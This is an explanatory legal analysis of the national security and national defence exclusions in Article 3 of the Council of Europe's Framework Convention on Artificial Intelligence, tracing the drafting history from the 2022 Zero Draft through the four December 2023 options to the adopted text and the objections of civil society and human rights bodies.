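# The national security exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI Convention

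## What the Convention requires and what Article 3 leaves out

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), no. 225 in the Council's treaty series, is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. States negotiated it from 2022 to 2024 in the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI). The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A state that joins promises to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, however, a state need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. Critics object that AI can do the most harm in these fields, while defenders answer that human rights law applies there anyway.

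The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. Ten governments founded it in London in 1949, and it now has 46 members, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine, none of which belongs to the EU. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that bind its members. It works largely through treaties, which each state is free to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (ECHR). It binds all 46 members, and people who think a member has violated their rights can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The AI treaty is also open to the eleven non-member states that helped to negotiate it, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not bound by the ECHR.

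As a framework convention, the Convention commits states to broad principles and leaves them a good deal of discretion over how to carry these out. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the "framework" form to a feasibility study that a preparatory committee published in December 2020. The study gave three reasons for the looser form: detailed rules for AI might be premature, states would more readily accept general ones, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation with roots in product safety law, and it sorts AI systems by level of risk.

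A state or the EU must ratify the Convention, not just sign it, to be bound by it as a Party. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that threshold was met. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed one ratification, the EU's.

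### The duties that an exclusion switches off

In the official text from the Council of Europe (2024), the main duties stand in Chapters II to VI. Chapter II contains the general ones, to protect human rights and democratic processes. The more specific duties include these:

- Transparency and oversight (Article 8). Each Party needs requirements that fit the context and the risk, including some way to identify AI-generated content.
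- Accountability (Article 9) for the harm that AI activities do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- Remedies (Article 14). Where a system could significantly affect human rights, someone has to document it and its use, and give that information to the bodies with authority to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected get it as well, in enough detail to contest a decision. They must also have an effective way to complain.
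- Safeguards and notice (Article 15). People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have procedural safeguards, and people who interact with an AI system should, as the context allows, learn that it is not a human.
- Risk management (Article 16). Each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, with written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

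Article 26, in Chapter VII, also requires each Party to set up or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention. The mechanism must be independent and impartial, and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs to do this.

Phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "as appropriate" soften many of these duties, and a Party owes remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The Convention also gives no one a new right. According to paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters meant to help states carry out their existing human rights obligations without creating new rights or obligations. The report helps in reading the treaty but does not count as an authoritative interpretation of it.

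The Convention grants no human rights, so excluding an activity from it cannot deprive anyone of one. People may, however, lose the procedures and institutions it requires, namely risk assessments, documentation, notice and an oversight body. How much this matters depends on how well existing human rights law works without them.

### Public authorities, companies and research

Article 3(1) covers AI activities, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it treats the public and private sectors differently. Under subparagraph (a), a Party "shall apply this Convention" to the activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly, from municipal to supranational bodies, and also covers companies that work under a public contract. An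 intelligence service is a public authority on any ordinary reading, so without a special clause the whole Convention would apply to it.

Subparagraph (b) covers the rest of the private sector and requires less. A Party must "address risks and impacts" from private AI activities, either by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary. It must state its choice in a formal declaration, so that other governments and the public can see it.

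Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Report, once developers make a system available, the system, including its design and development, must in principle comply with the Convention.

### National security: Article 3(2)

Under the national security clause, a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exclusion comes "with the understanding that" these activities are "consistent with applicable international law, including international human rights law obligations", and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes.

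Under the first part, a Party may apply the treaty to its intelligence services but does not have to. The French text, which has equal authority, supports the same reading. In the bilingual edition of the Council of Europe (2024), with the French as corrected in April 2025, a Party "n'est pas tenue d'appliquer" (is not obliged to apply) the Convention. Two governments could ratify the treaty and both comply with it, even if only one held its security service to Article 16.

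A Party has to do very little to use the exclusion. The Convention does not define "national security interests" or set out a procedure for invoking them. A Party must declare how it will deal with private companies, but it need not declare or justify leaving out its security services. Its periodic reports under Article 24 cover only what it has done to give effect to Article 3(1). The overseer under Article 26 checks compliance with the Convention's obligations, so it has nothing to check where a Party has no obligations. Article 34 bars all reservations except one for federal states, so no government could have excluded national security by reservation when ratifying, but Article 3(2) makes such a reservation unnecessary.

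The proviso limits the exclusion less than a quick reading suggests. The wording "provided that" would have made respect for human rights a condition of the exclusion, so a security service that broke human rights law would have fallen back under the Convention. The actual wording, "with the understanding that", sounds more like a shared assumption, and the treaty attaches no consequence if that assumption turns out to be false. One could still argue that the proviso is a condition, since treaty interpretation takes account of a treaty's purpose, and the purpose here is full consistency with human rights. But even on that reading, the proviso refers only to law already "applicable" to the Party. Article 21 separately prevents the Convention from limiting existing rights and obligations, so the ECHR would still bind its members without the proviso.

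Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report comments on this clause in firmer terms. National security activities "must nevertheless be conducted" in line with international law, because many human rights treaties cover national security. The paragraph names the ECHR, the American Convention on Human Rights, and the two 1966 United Nations covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. If a national security activity interferes with human rights, the interference must be provided for by law and respect the essence of the right. Where the applicable treaty requires it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

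Under paragraph 32, the exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so it can cover a private company that builds or runs a system for a security service. But it applies "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. A dual-use system, which has both security and other uses, therefore stays inside the Convention for the other uses. Suppose a city's police use a face recognition system to search for burglars, and the domestic intelligence service uses the same software to look for foreign agents. The Convention covers the first use, but the second can fall outside it.

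The drafters also keep ordinary law enforcement within the Convention's scope, including the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crimes and threats to public security, as long as the Party's national security interests "are not at stake". A burglary is easy to classify, but a terrorism investigation, or the surveillance of a protest movement that a government regards as subversive, is much harder because it may concern both a crime and national security. The Convention doesn't give anyone else the task of classifying such cases, so the Party will do so in the first instance.

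### National defence: Article 3(4)

The defence clause is shorter: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It contains neither the phrase "shall not be required" nor a proviso. A government can still hold its armed forces to the same standards under its own law, but it cannot bring them under the treaty.

The drafters took this sentence from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's 1949 founding treaty, and changed only the last words. In the Statute, national defence lies outside the scope of the Council of Europe itself. Article 1(d) is also hard to change. The Committee of Ministers can recommend amending most of the Statute by two-thirds of the votes cast, but it needs a unanimous vote for Article 1(d) and four other articles. An organisation with no competence over defence could hardly have written a treaty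 on military AI, so there was little to negotiate. As with national security, the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report notes that international law still covers AI in national defence.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention because Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute places defence outside the organisation's scope. The drafters chose to add the national security exclusion in Article 3(2). Article 1(d) does not mention national security, and the ECHR, another Council of Europe treaty, applies to intelligence work.

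The line between the two clauses is not always clear. A military intelligence agency that monitors civilian communications at home might invoke either one. Article 3(4) would be more favorable to the agency because it has no proviso, although the human rights treaties that bind its government would apply either way.

### Exclusion and restriction

Article 3(2) is a scope exclusion, which takes a whole field of activity outside the treaty. Treaties can also accommodate national security with a restriction clause, which keeps the activity within the treaty but allows limits on particular rights or duties under stated conditions. The ECHR does this in Articles 8 to 11, which protect private life, religion, expression, and assembly and association. A state may limit these rights only if the limit has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes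 being proportionate. National security is a legitimate aim under Articles 8, 10 and 11, but not under Article 9, on religion.

Suppose a security service uses an AI system to pick out suspicious people from telephone records. Under Article 8 of the ECHR, a government that invokes national security must still show which law allows the practice and why nothing milder would do, and a court can disagree. Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, invoking national security is almost enough by itself. Once the activity counts as related to national security, none of the duties on documentation, risk assessment, notice and oversight apply, and the government need not show that setting aside any one of them was necessary.

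A restriction clause would have distinguished between these duties. A security service could justify withholding notice from a suspect, because telling them about the system might ruin the investigation. It would find it harder to justify refusing to assess the system's error rate even in private, or to show the results to an overseer with security clearance. The Convention already allows some secrecy of this kind. Article 14 requires the documentation to go to "bodies authorised to access that information", but to the people affected only where appropriate. Article 8 allows the transparency requirements to vary with the context.

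The ECHR test still applies despite the exclusion, as defenders of the exclusion can fairly point out. A European government that leaves its security service out of the Convention still has to justify the telephone surveillance in Strasbourg if someone brings a case. But it is difficult for people to bring a case when they do not know the system exists, and the duties to document and to notify would have helped them find out. The defence is weaker still for Parties outside Europe. If the United States or Japan ratified the Convention, the "applicable" law in the proviso would include the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which both have joined, but not the ECHR. No international court hears complaints from individuals under that covenant.

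## How the clause entered the drafts, June 2022 to December 2023

The first draft of the Convention excluded national defence but not national security. It covered intelligence services, and a government could invoke national security only to limit a few transparency rights. Eighteen months later, states had four clauses on national security to choose from, two of which would let a Party exclude national security from the treaty entirely.

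Four public drafts show the change, but not who wanted it. The Chair of the CAI proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 30 June 2022. The Chair and the Secretariat, the Council of Europe staff who serve the committee, then prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, followed the states' first reading of that text. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, contains the outcome of the second reading and was the starting point for the third and final one.

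| Date of draft | National defence | National security |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Outside the treaty (Article 4(2)) | Inside; a ground for restricting the transparency rights in Article 7 (Article 8) |
| 6 January 2023 | Outside the treaty (Article 4(3)) | Inside; not named, but Article 21 allows restrictions for "a legitimate public interest" |
| 7 July 2023 | Inside; a ground for restricting the principles in Chapter III | Inside; a ground for restricting the principles in Chapter III |
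| 18 December 2023 | Outside the treaty, in a clause of its own | Undecided: options A, A2, B and C |

### The Zero Draft and the comments on it

Article 4(1) of the Zero Draft applied the treaty to the AI activities of both public and private actors. The civil liberties group Statewatch published the draft in January 2023, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with a summary that wrongly limits the treaty to the public sector.

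Article 7 gave people affected by an AI system the right to learn of its use, have a human review its decisions, get an explanation and know when they were dealing with a machine. Article 8 let national law restrict these rights on several grounds, including national security, where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". No such clause applied to the rest of the treaty. Article 11 required a method for assessing risks, and Article 14 banned public authorities from using biometrics to "identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals", with no exception for security services. So a domestic intelligence service could have withheld notice from a suspect, but it would still have had to assess its system's risks and, on a broad reading of the ban, stop using face recognition. The text was only the Chair's opening proposal, and few interior ministries were likely to accept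 those limits.

The Secretariat collected comments from seven member states, Japan, and various companies, Council of Europe bodies and civil society groups in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan found the scope article unclear and too broad. Because AI is generally dual-use, Japan doubted that intended applications could be sharply separated during design and development. For example, a model that finds vehicles in satellite images can serve traffic planners or artillery officers, and its developers may not know which when they train it. Japan also asked how "national defense" differed from "national security", which it took to be broader. It did not ask for a national security exclusion, and its doubt about dual-use systems applies to any clause that sorts AI by purpose, including the one that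 states eventually adopted.

The International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers, wanted the defence clause deleted. It understood that the clause came from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, but pointed out that armed forces often develop technology that later finds civilian uses. It also argued that the Council of Europe's lack of competence over defence does not put defence beyond the Council's human rights law. The ECHR has an article on derogations in time of war, which would make little sense if the ECHR did not apply to war. This is a good answer to the view that the Statute settles the matter, although a treaty that protects soldiers' and civilians' rights in general differs considerably from one that regulates the design of military systems.

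ALLAI, a Dutch non-profit that works on responsible AI, accepted the defence exclusion because it followed from the Council of Europe's mandate. But it suggested a paragraph in which the Parties would acknowledge the dangers of autonomous weapons and an AI arms race and commit to further agreements. It also welcomed the Zero Draft for having fewer exceptions than the proposed EU AI Act.

Both organisations liked Article 8 much less. ALLAI thought its general wording could completely undermine the rights in Article 7, and proposed a higher bar, a formal process and a time limit for invoking restrictions. The jurists objected that the drafters had copied the grounds from the ECHR's article on private life, although Article 7 also served the right to an effective remedy and the right to a court, which the ECHR does not allow states to restrict in the same way. The Istanbul Bar Association warned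 that states could abuse such open-ended terms. These critics attacked a restriction clause in 2022 as too generous to governments, but a year later civil society groups were asking for one to avoid something worse.

### The two drafts of January and July 2023

The Revised Zero Draft kept the defence exclusion and removed the outright bans, along with a reference in the preamble to "unrestricted mass surveillance". Its restriction clause, now Article 21, no longer listed national security, but the phrase "a legitimate public interest" would surely include it. Under the new wording, restrictions "may only" be provided for by law where necessary and proportionate. The jurists had complained that the earlier wording did not make these standards mandatory.

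Article 5(b) of the same draft was potentially more important. It required that any interference with human rights from a public authority's use of AI accord with the law and be necessary in a democratic society. This is essentially the ECHR test, but in a treaty that the United States and Japan could join. Without a national security exclusion, the test would have bound their intelligence services too. The July draft replaced the test with a duty to keep AI activities compatible with the human rights obligations each Party already had.

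Civil society groups focused on the scope article. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (April 2023) described national security and dual-use systems as a "thorny issue" that had persisted for several years. The organisation, an observer at the CAI, wanted the states to remove the defence clause or replace it with more general wording that did not mention defence, leaving "the appropriate bodies" to interpret it.

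The Consolidated Working Draft of July seemed to go further than that. Its scope article excluded neither defence nor national security. The opening of Chapter III allowed restrictions on the treaty's principles for national security, defence, public safety and many other purposes, but only where the Party's domestic law and international obligations "already permitted" them. The word "already" would have made it difficult for a government to invent new exceptions for AI. But the clause contained no necessity test of its own, so a Party with permissive surveillance laws could have relied on them as far as its international obligations allowed. The clause also covered only the principles in Chapter III, such as transparency and accountability. The duties on remedies and risk management, in later chapters, had no comparable exception.

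The draft is not evidence that states had agreed to any of this. An asterisk marks both the scope article and the opening of Chapter III, which means, according to the draft's disclaimer, that they were proposals by the Chair that the committee had not yet discussed. A month earlier, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had reported that the draft then under discussion excluded defence and that states were discussing a broader carve-out for national security. The July wording looks more like the Chair's attempt to prevent that carve-out, or at least to offer an alternative, than like a decision to cover intelligence work.

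### The case for a restriction clause

On 4 July, three days before the date on that draft, civil society participants in the CAI wrote to its Chair and Secretariat. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* sets out their demands: a binding treaty "without blanket exemptions" for national defence or national security, public impact assessments for AI systems that public bodies use, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and independent oversight. The signatories included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and ALLAI, which had been willing to accept the defence exclusion the year before.

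The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that on 5 September 2023, ahead of a drafting session, civil society groups urged member states to avoid references to "national security" that could weaken the treaty. The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, set out the legal argument in a position paper that month, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*.

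CINGO started from the ECHR and the two UN covenants, which deal with national security through restriction clauses. The Strasbourg court gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", some room to weigh security against rights, but CINGO stressed that this margin is not a blanket exception. It saw no reason for a new treaty on human rights and AI to be more lenient than the ECHR.

Supporters of an exclusion answered that the ECHR would apply anyway as *lex generalis*, the general law that remains in force where a special treaty has no rule. CINGO replied that the ECHR would not apply to every country. Mexico, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel were taking part in the negotiations, and states elsewhere could join later. The ECHR's standards would apply to these countries only if the new treaty stated them.

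That reply works for Parties outside Europe. For the Council of Europe's members, the better argument is about the additional duties on documentation, risk assessment and oversight, which CINGO did not discuss in its paper.

CINGO would have accepted a treaty that did not mention national security, leaving national courts to weigh national security against human rights under the treaties that bind their country. Failing that, it would have accepted a treaty that mentioned national security "only as a legitimate ground for restrictions" of the rights in the Convention, provided these restrictions were clearly established by law and were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

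The fallback wording referred to restricting rights, but as Stoyanova shows, the July draft had removed most of the concrete individual rights in the earlier drafts, such as access to records and human review. The remaining provisions were mainly duties on governments. A clause modelled on the ECHR would therefore have needed some technical adaptation to make clear that a government had to justify each duty it set aside.

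### The four options of December 2023

The restriction wording in Chapter III had disappeared by December, and the draft from that month instead offered four proposals for the scope article. All four mentioned national security, so none met the first of CINGO's two acceptable outcomes, a text that did not mention it. The earlier example of a security service that uses AI to pick out suspicious people from telephone records shows the differences between the proposals most clearly.

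Under Option A, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI systems that protect "essential national security interests", including in foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. The service could skip the Convention's requirements, including risk assessment and documentation. But the exclusion held only "if" the service's activities complied with international law, including human rights law, and respected democratic institutions and processes. Compliance was a condition of the exclusion, unlike in the proviso that states later adopted. If the telephone searches violated the right to privacy, the service would lose the exclusion and the Convention would apply in full. However, someone would first have to establish the violation, and the service would have had no duty under the Convention to keep the records that might prove it.

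Option A2, a variant of this, covered activities that "seek to protect" an essential security interest, so a government could rely on its aim even if the system did not work. It kept the condition about international law but dropped the one about democratic institutions. The draft puts "shall not be required" and the reference to intelligence work in square brackets, which mark wording that states had not yet agreed on.

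Option B was what lawyers call a self-judging clause. It would have left a Party free to adopt whatever measures it "determines are necessary" for its national security, in keeping with its other duties under international law. It excluded nothing outright, so the Convention would have applied to the telephone searches until the government decided that security required otherwise. An outside body could hardly have disputed that decision except by pointing to some other rule of international law. The interests also did not have to be "essential". Option B sounds milder than an exclusion, but it may have been the most attractive of the four options for a government that wanted wide discretion.

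Option C was a restriction clause. A Party could "restrict the application of provisions" of the Convention if the AI activities were necessary to protect essential national security interests and complied with international law. The Convention would apply to the security service by default, and the government would have to choose which provisions to restrict, a choice that an overseer could check.

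Even so, Option C fell well short of what CINGO had asked for. It required the *activity* to be necessary, but not the restriction. Once the service had shown that it needed to search telephone records, it could have claimed exemption from notice, documentation and risk assessment together, without explaining why a confidential risk assessment would endanger anyone. Option C also did not require a clear legal basis or proportionality. The Zero Draft had required restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, and had allowed them only for the rights in Article 7.

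There was only one proposal on defence, and it had no brackets. Under it, the Convention "shall not apply" to AI systems used for purposes "pertaining to national defence". Despite the Chair's hopes in July, the exclusion was back in much the same form as in 2022.

### Who wanted the exclusion

The December draft does not attribute its options to particular states. Observers from civil society and business could attend the CAI's plenary sessions, but a drafting group open only to states wrote the text. According to a Euractiv report quoted by Statewatch, the United States had requested this arrangement so that countries' positions would not become public. The report's anonymous sources added that the committee never formally adopted the arrangement, and that the Secretariat, under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as adopted.

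The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the February plenary records the official explanation. The Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, complained that leaks had identified the positions of specific delegations, and argued that delegates in international negotiations must be able to take positions without the public quoting them. The Secretariat had already raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential". Officials interviewed for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) also defended the states-only group as faster and more candid. One drawback, according to Hoxtell, was that civil society and business representatives could not show the classified texts to their own members for comment.

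The secrecy matters especially for the second half of 2023. As Stoyanova documents, the committee told the Secretariat in June to organise informal meetings of the drafting group until December, to look for solutions to outstanding issues. During that period the Chair's restriction clause disappeared and the four options appeared. Stoyanova asked the Secretariat for the preparatory papers and learned on 1 April 2025 that these, "including the positions of different states", are not publicly accessible. This is normal for the Council of Europe. In 1965 its governments rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory works of its treaties and agreed on explanatory reports that would not reveal what individual delegations had argued. A court therefore has the published drafts but not the states' arguments for preferring one wording to another.

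American officials argued for including national security in the treaty, according to Hoxtell's interviews, although the United States reportedly wanted both the closed meetings and a treaty without binding rules for private companies. They did so partly because governments that disrespect human rights would then have to accept limits on their security services before they could join. They also thought that democracies should not make exceptions for themselves in a treaty meant to set a global standard. On this account, they gave way because the EU and other states could not change their positions. The interviewees are anonymous and were describing their own side's motives or those of people they had negotiated with, so this evidence is moderately strong, but it fits the EU's own papers.

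The European Commission wanted a treaty that matched the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. Its proposed negotiating instructions, in the *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), required full compatibility with the Act and did not mention national security. The member states' governments then considered the mandate in the Council of the European Union, an EU institution separate from the Council of Europe. In October 2022 the Czech Presidency gave them two versions in the Council's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). One stated that national security remained the sole responsibility of each member state and did not ask for the Convention's scope to match the Act's. Under the other, the EU would try to keep national security out of the Convention, "contrary to what is provided for in the zero draft", because the AI Act excluded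 it.

That last claim was true only of the version of the Act that the member states wanted. Hoxtell notes that the Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded military purposes but did not expressly exempt national security. The member states were adding that exemption themselves. They authorised the negotiations on 21 November 2022, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), and according to Hoxtell the Commission received no mandate to include national security in the treaty.

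The Commission's position had become public by January 2024. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, a summary of press reports, reported that the Commission supported an exclusion for AI systems developed "exclusively" for national security and defence. None of the December options on national security contained the word "exclusively". If a security service used a commercial translation system on intercepted calls, the Commission's exclusion would not obviously apply, but Option A could cover that use. This lends some support to the complaint in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* that the push for alignment led to carve-outs much broader than the AI Act's.

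The argument for aligning the convention with the AI Act was also incomplete. The AI Act excludes national security because the EU's founding treaties reserve it to the member states. The Council of Europe has no such restriction, and every EU member state belongs to it. The Commission could have negotiated on matters within the EU's powers while the member states negotiated on national security. One of the two Czech versions provided for a similar division, with the Commission and the governments cooperating closely on subjects that fell partly within the powers of each.

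## The last negotiations and the adopted text, January to September 2024

In March 2024 the states replaced the four options with a single clause, a looser version of Option A. Civil society groups, human rights bodies and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly objected to it, without effect. But public debate focused much more on private companies than on security services.

### The open letters

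AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, published an open letter with more than 30 other organisations in January, while the CAI was meeting in Strasbourg. It collected the signatures together with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented CINGO in the negotiations. The list grew as the final session approached. ARTICLE 19's undated copy of the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* has about 50 organisations, AlgorithmWatch's copy (2024), dated 5 March, has just over 90, and ECNL's later copy (2024) has about 100. One signatory was EUROMIL, a federation of soldiers' associations and trade unions.

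The March letter demanded that states cover the public and private sectors equally and "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". Its signatories argued that nothing justified an unconditional waiver of the safeguards that international, European and national law usually provide in these fields. This overstated the problem, because none of the December options waived any existing law.

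AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* (2024), the press release for the letter, argues more convincingly that "national security" is a vague term that a government could stretch to cover face recognition in public places, border control or the scanning of social media profiles. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report partly addresses this concern, since it lists policing, immigration and border control among the public activities that Parties have to consider when they apply the treaty. A government that wanted to exclude its border systems would have to claim that they concerned national security and not just migration, though it would not have to make that claim to anyone in particular.

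Even the campaigners focused more on the treaty's coverage of companies than on security and defence. The letter of 5 March contains only two sentences of argument about security and defence. In January, AlgorithmWatch's *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation* had attacked "security hardliners" in its headline but presented the letter itself as a call to keep tech companies in check. Press and legal commentary had the same emphasis. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), from the American law firm Akin Gump, reported that the January plenary ended in stalemate over a US-led effort to limit the treaty to public bodies. In March, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the same dispute and a separate open letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed by hundreds of AI experts.

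This is probably because governments openly disagreed about whether the convention should cover companies, and the American signature depended on the result. No government seems to have argued in public for covering national security. The European Commission supported the exclusion, and the American preference for including security work became known only later, through Hoxtell's interviews.

### The final session, 11 to 14 March

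The CAI reached agreement on 14 March, the last day of its final plenary. It agreed that each Party would declare how it will deal with the private sector, as Article 3(1)(b) now provides. It also adopted the national security exclusion and replaced the December wording on defence with the sentence from the Council of Europe's Statute.

Observers had little chance to respond. In a Council of Europe report of April 2024, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who attended several plenaries for the Parliamentary Assembly, says that the states-only drafting group decided some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, at the very last stage. She says the plenary then had no time for meaningful analysis or debate.

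According to Ævarsdóttir, the duty to report under Article 24 was part of the compromise on scope. Governments got discretion over companies, and in return they had to tell the other Parties how they used it. They accepted no such duty in return for the national security exclusion.

### From Option A to Article 3(2)

Option A in the December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) and Article 3(2) of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) both begin with the rule that a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention". After that, the wording differs as follows.

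| Option A, December 2023 | Article 3(2), as adopted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "design, development, use or decommissioning" of AI systems | "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems | Slightly wider, in line with the rest of the treaty |
| "to protect" | "related to the protection of" | Wider |
| "essential national security interests" | "its national security interests" | Wider, although the interests must be the Party's own |
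| "including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence related activities" | No equivalent | Less guidance on what the exclusion covers |
| "if such activities are conducted" lawfully | "with the understanding that such activities are conducted" lawfully | Compliance is no longer clearly a condition |
| Respect for "democratic institutions and processes" | Respect for "its democratic institutions and processes" | Other countries' institutions drop out |

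With the word "essential" in the text, a court or an overseer could have tested whether an interest qualified. If a security service used AI to scan social media for people planning to block a motorway, a government might well call open roads a national security interest, but it would have a harder time calling them an essential one. The change from "to protect" to "related to the protection of" also loosens the required connection between the use of AI and national security. Software that sorts job applications for an intelligence agency does not itself protect the country, but it arguably relates to protecting it.

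Foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence work stayed outside the treaty after the drafters dropped the reference to it, since it is the most obvious example of a national security activity. The reference was only an illustration, but it would have suggested what sort of activity the drafters had in mind. Without it, a government can more easily argue that the exclusion covers purely domestic surveillance.

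The added "its" before "democratic institutions" matters for operations abroad. If an intelligence service used AI-generated propaganda to influence another country's election, it would fail Option A's requirement to respect democratic institutions, at least on a natural reading. Article 3(2) covers only the Party's own institutions. The operation might still violate international law, which the proviso also mentions, but that is harder to argue.

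Replacing "if" matters most, because it turns a condition into what reads more like an assumption. Under Option A, whether the Convention applied would have depended on whether a security service was complying with human rights law, so an overseer would have had a reason to ask. Under the adopted wording, compliance probably does not affect whether the Convention applies.

The rest of Article 3 supports this reading. Article 3(3) plainly sets a condition, since it excludes research "unless" testing could interfere with human rights. Article 3(1)(b), on companies, contains a plain prohibition that a Party "may not derogate from" its human rights obligations. The drafters used neither form in Article 3(2). The French text has "étant entendu que" (it being understood that), which is no firmer than the English. The states had also seen "if" in Options A, A2 and C, and chose different wording.

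Some evidence suggests that the proviso does impose a duty. The Council of Europe's press release on the adoption, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy reproduces, says that Parties "will be obliged to ensure" that excluded activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The Explanatory Report's "must nevertheless" also suggests a duty. But even if there is one, breaching it would not necessarily make the rest of the Convention apply to the excluded activities. That would be clear only if complying with the proviso were a condition of the exclusion.

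Governments may have had a legitimate reason for avoiding a condition. Whether surveillance was proportionate is often unclear until a court rules, perhaps years later, and until then a service would not have known whether the Convention applied to it. A restriction clause would also have avoided this problem, because the Convention would have applied from the start.

The proviso was a defeat for civil society compared with the published December draft, since every option in that draft already referred to human rights law. Hoxtell counts it as a victory, and perhaps it was one compared with some harsher proposal in the closed meetings.

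### Objections from human rights bodies

Several official bodies criticised the text in the week of the final session. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, a group of independent national bodies that monitor human rights, had taken part as an observer. Its statement at the end of the plenary, reproduced in the Council of Europe report, said the Convention should also cover AI for national security. It mentioned heightened surveillance, data collection and decisions about perceived threats, and warned of harm to privacy, free movement, assembly, expression and other rights. The network accepted national security as a ground for restricting rights, as in the ECHR and the UN covenant on civil and political rights.

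The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights took a slightly different position on 13 March. She said that any exemption from the treaty's scope should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, but she did not rule exemptions out. In effect, she wanted governments to justify the exclusion itself by the same test they must already meet when they restrict a right.

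The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, was part of the Commission's delegation but publicly criticised the draft on 11 March. According to the summary in the Assembly's report, the Supervisor's main objections were that the provisions were too general, that the treaty might not cover companies and that it set no "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI. The summary contains no objection to the national security exclusion.

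### The Parliamentary Assembly's amendment

The Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March. The Assembly had to give an opinion before the ministers could adopt the treaty, but it could not change the text. It appointed Ævarsdóttir as rapporteur and considered the draft under an urgent procedure.

Ævarsdóttir was prepared to compromise on companies and thought it unrealistic to reopen that part of the deal, but she would not accept a full exemption for national security. She argued that the Council of Europe's powers in that field are not limited and that the ECHR already applies there. Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council's data protection treaty, also covers data processing for national security, but allows exceptions and restrictions. It is a strong precedent because it also deals with technical safeguards and is open to countries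 outside Europe. She added that the proviso did not change the nature of the exemption, and that governments would not even have to report on how they used it.

She proposed a restriction clause instead, based on Option C. A Party could restrict the application of the Convention's provisions if an AI activity was necessary to protect national security or national defence, complied with international law and respected the Party's democratic institutions. She also proposed deleting Article 3(4), so that the same rule would apply to national security and defence. She answered the defence argument based on the Statute much as the International Commission of Jurists had in 2022, by pointing out that the ECHR still covers military activities.

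Her amendment was far stricter than Article 3(2), but like the adopted text, it left out the word "essential". It also kept the main flaw of Option C, which required the activity, but not the restriction, to be necessary. Ævarsdóttir suggested that the Explanatory Report could spell out the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The draft report mentioned these tests only as requirements of other treaties.

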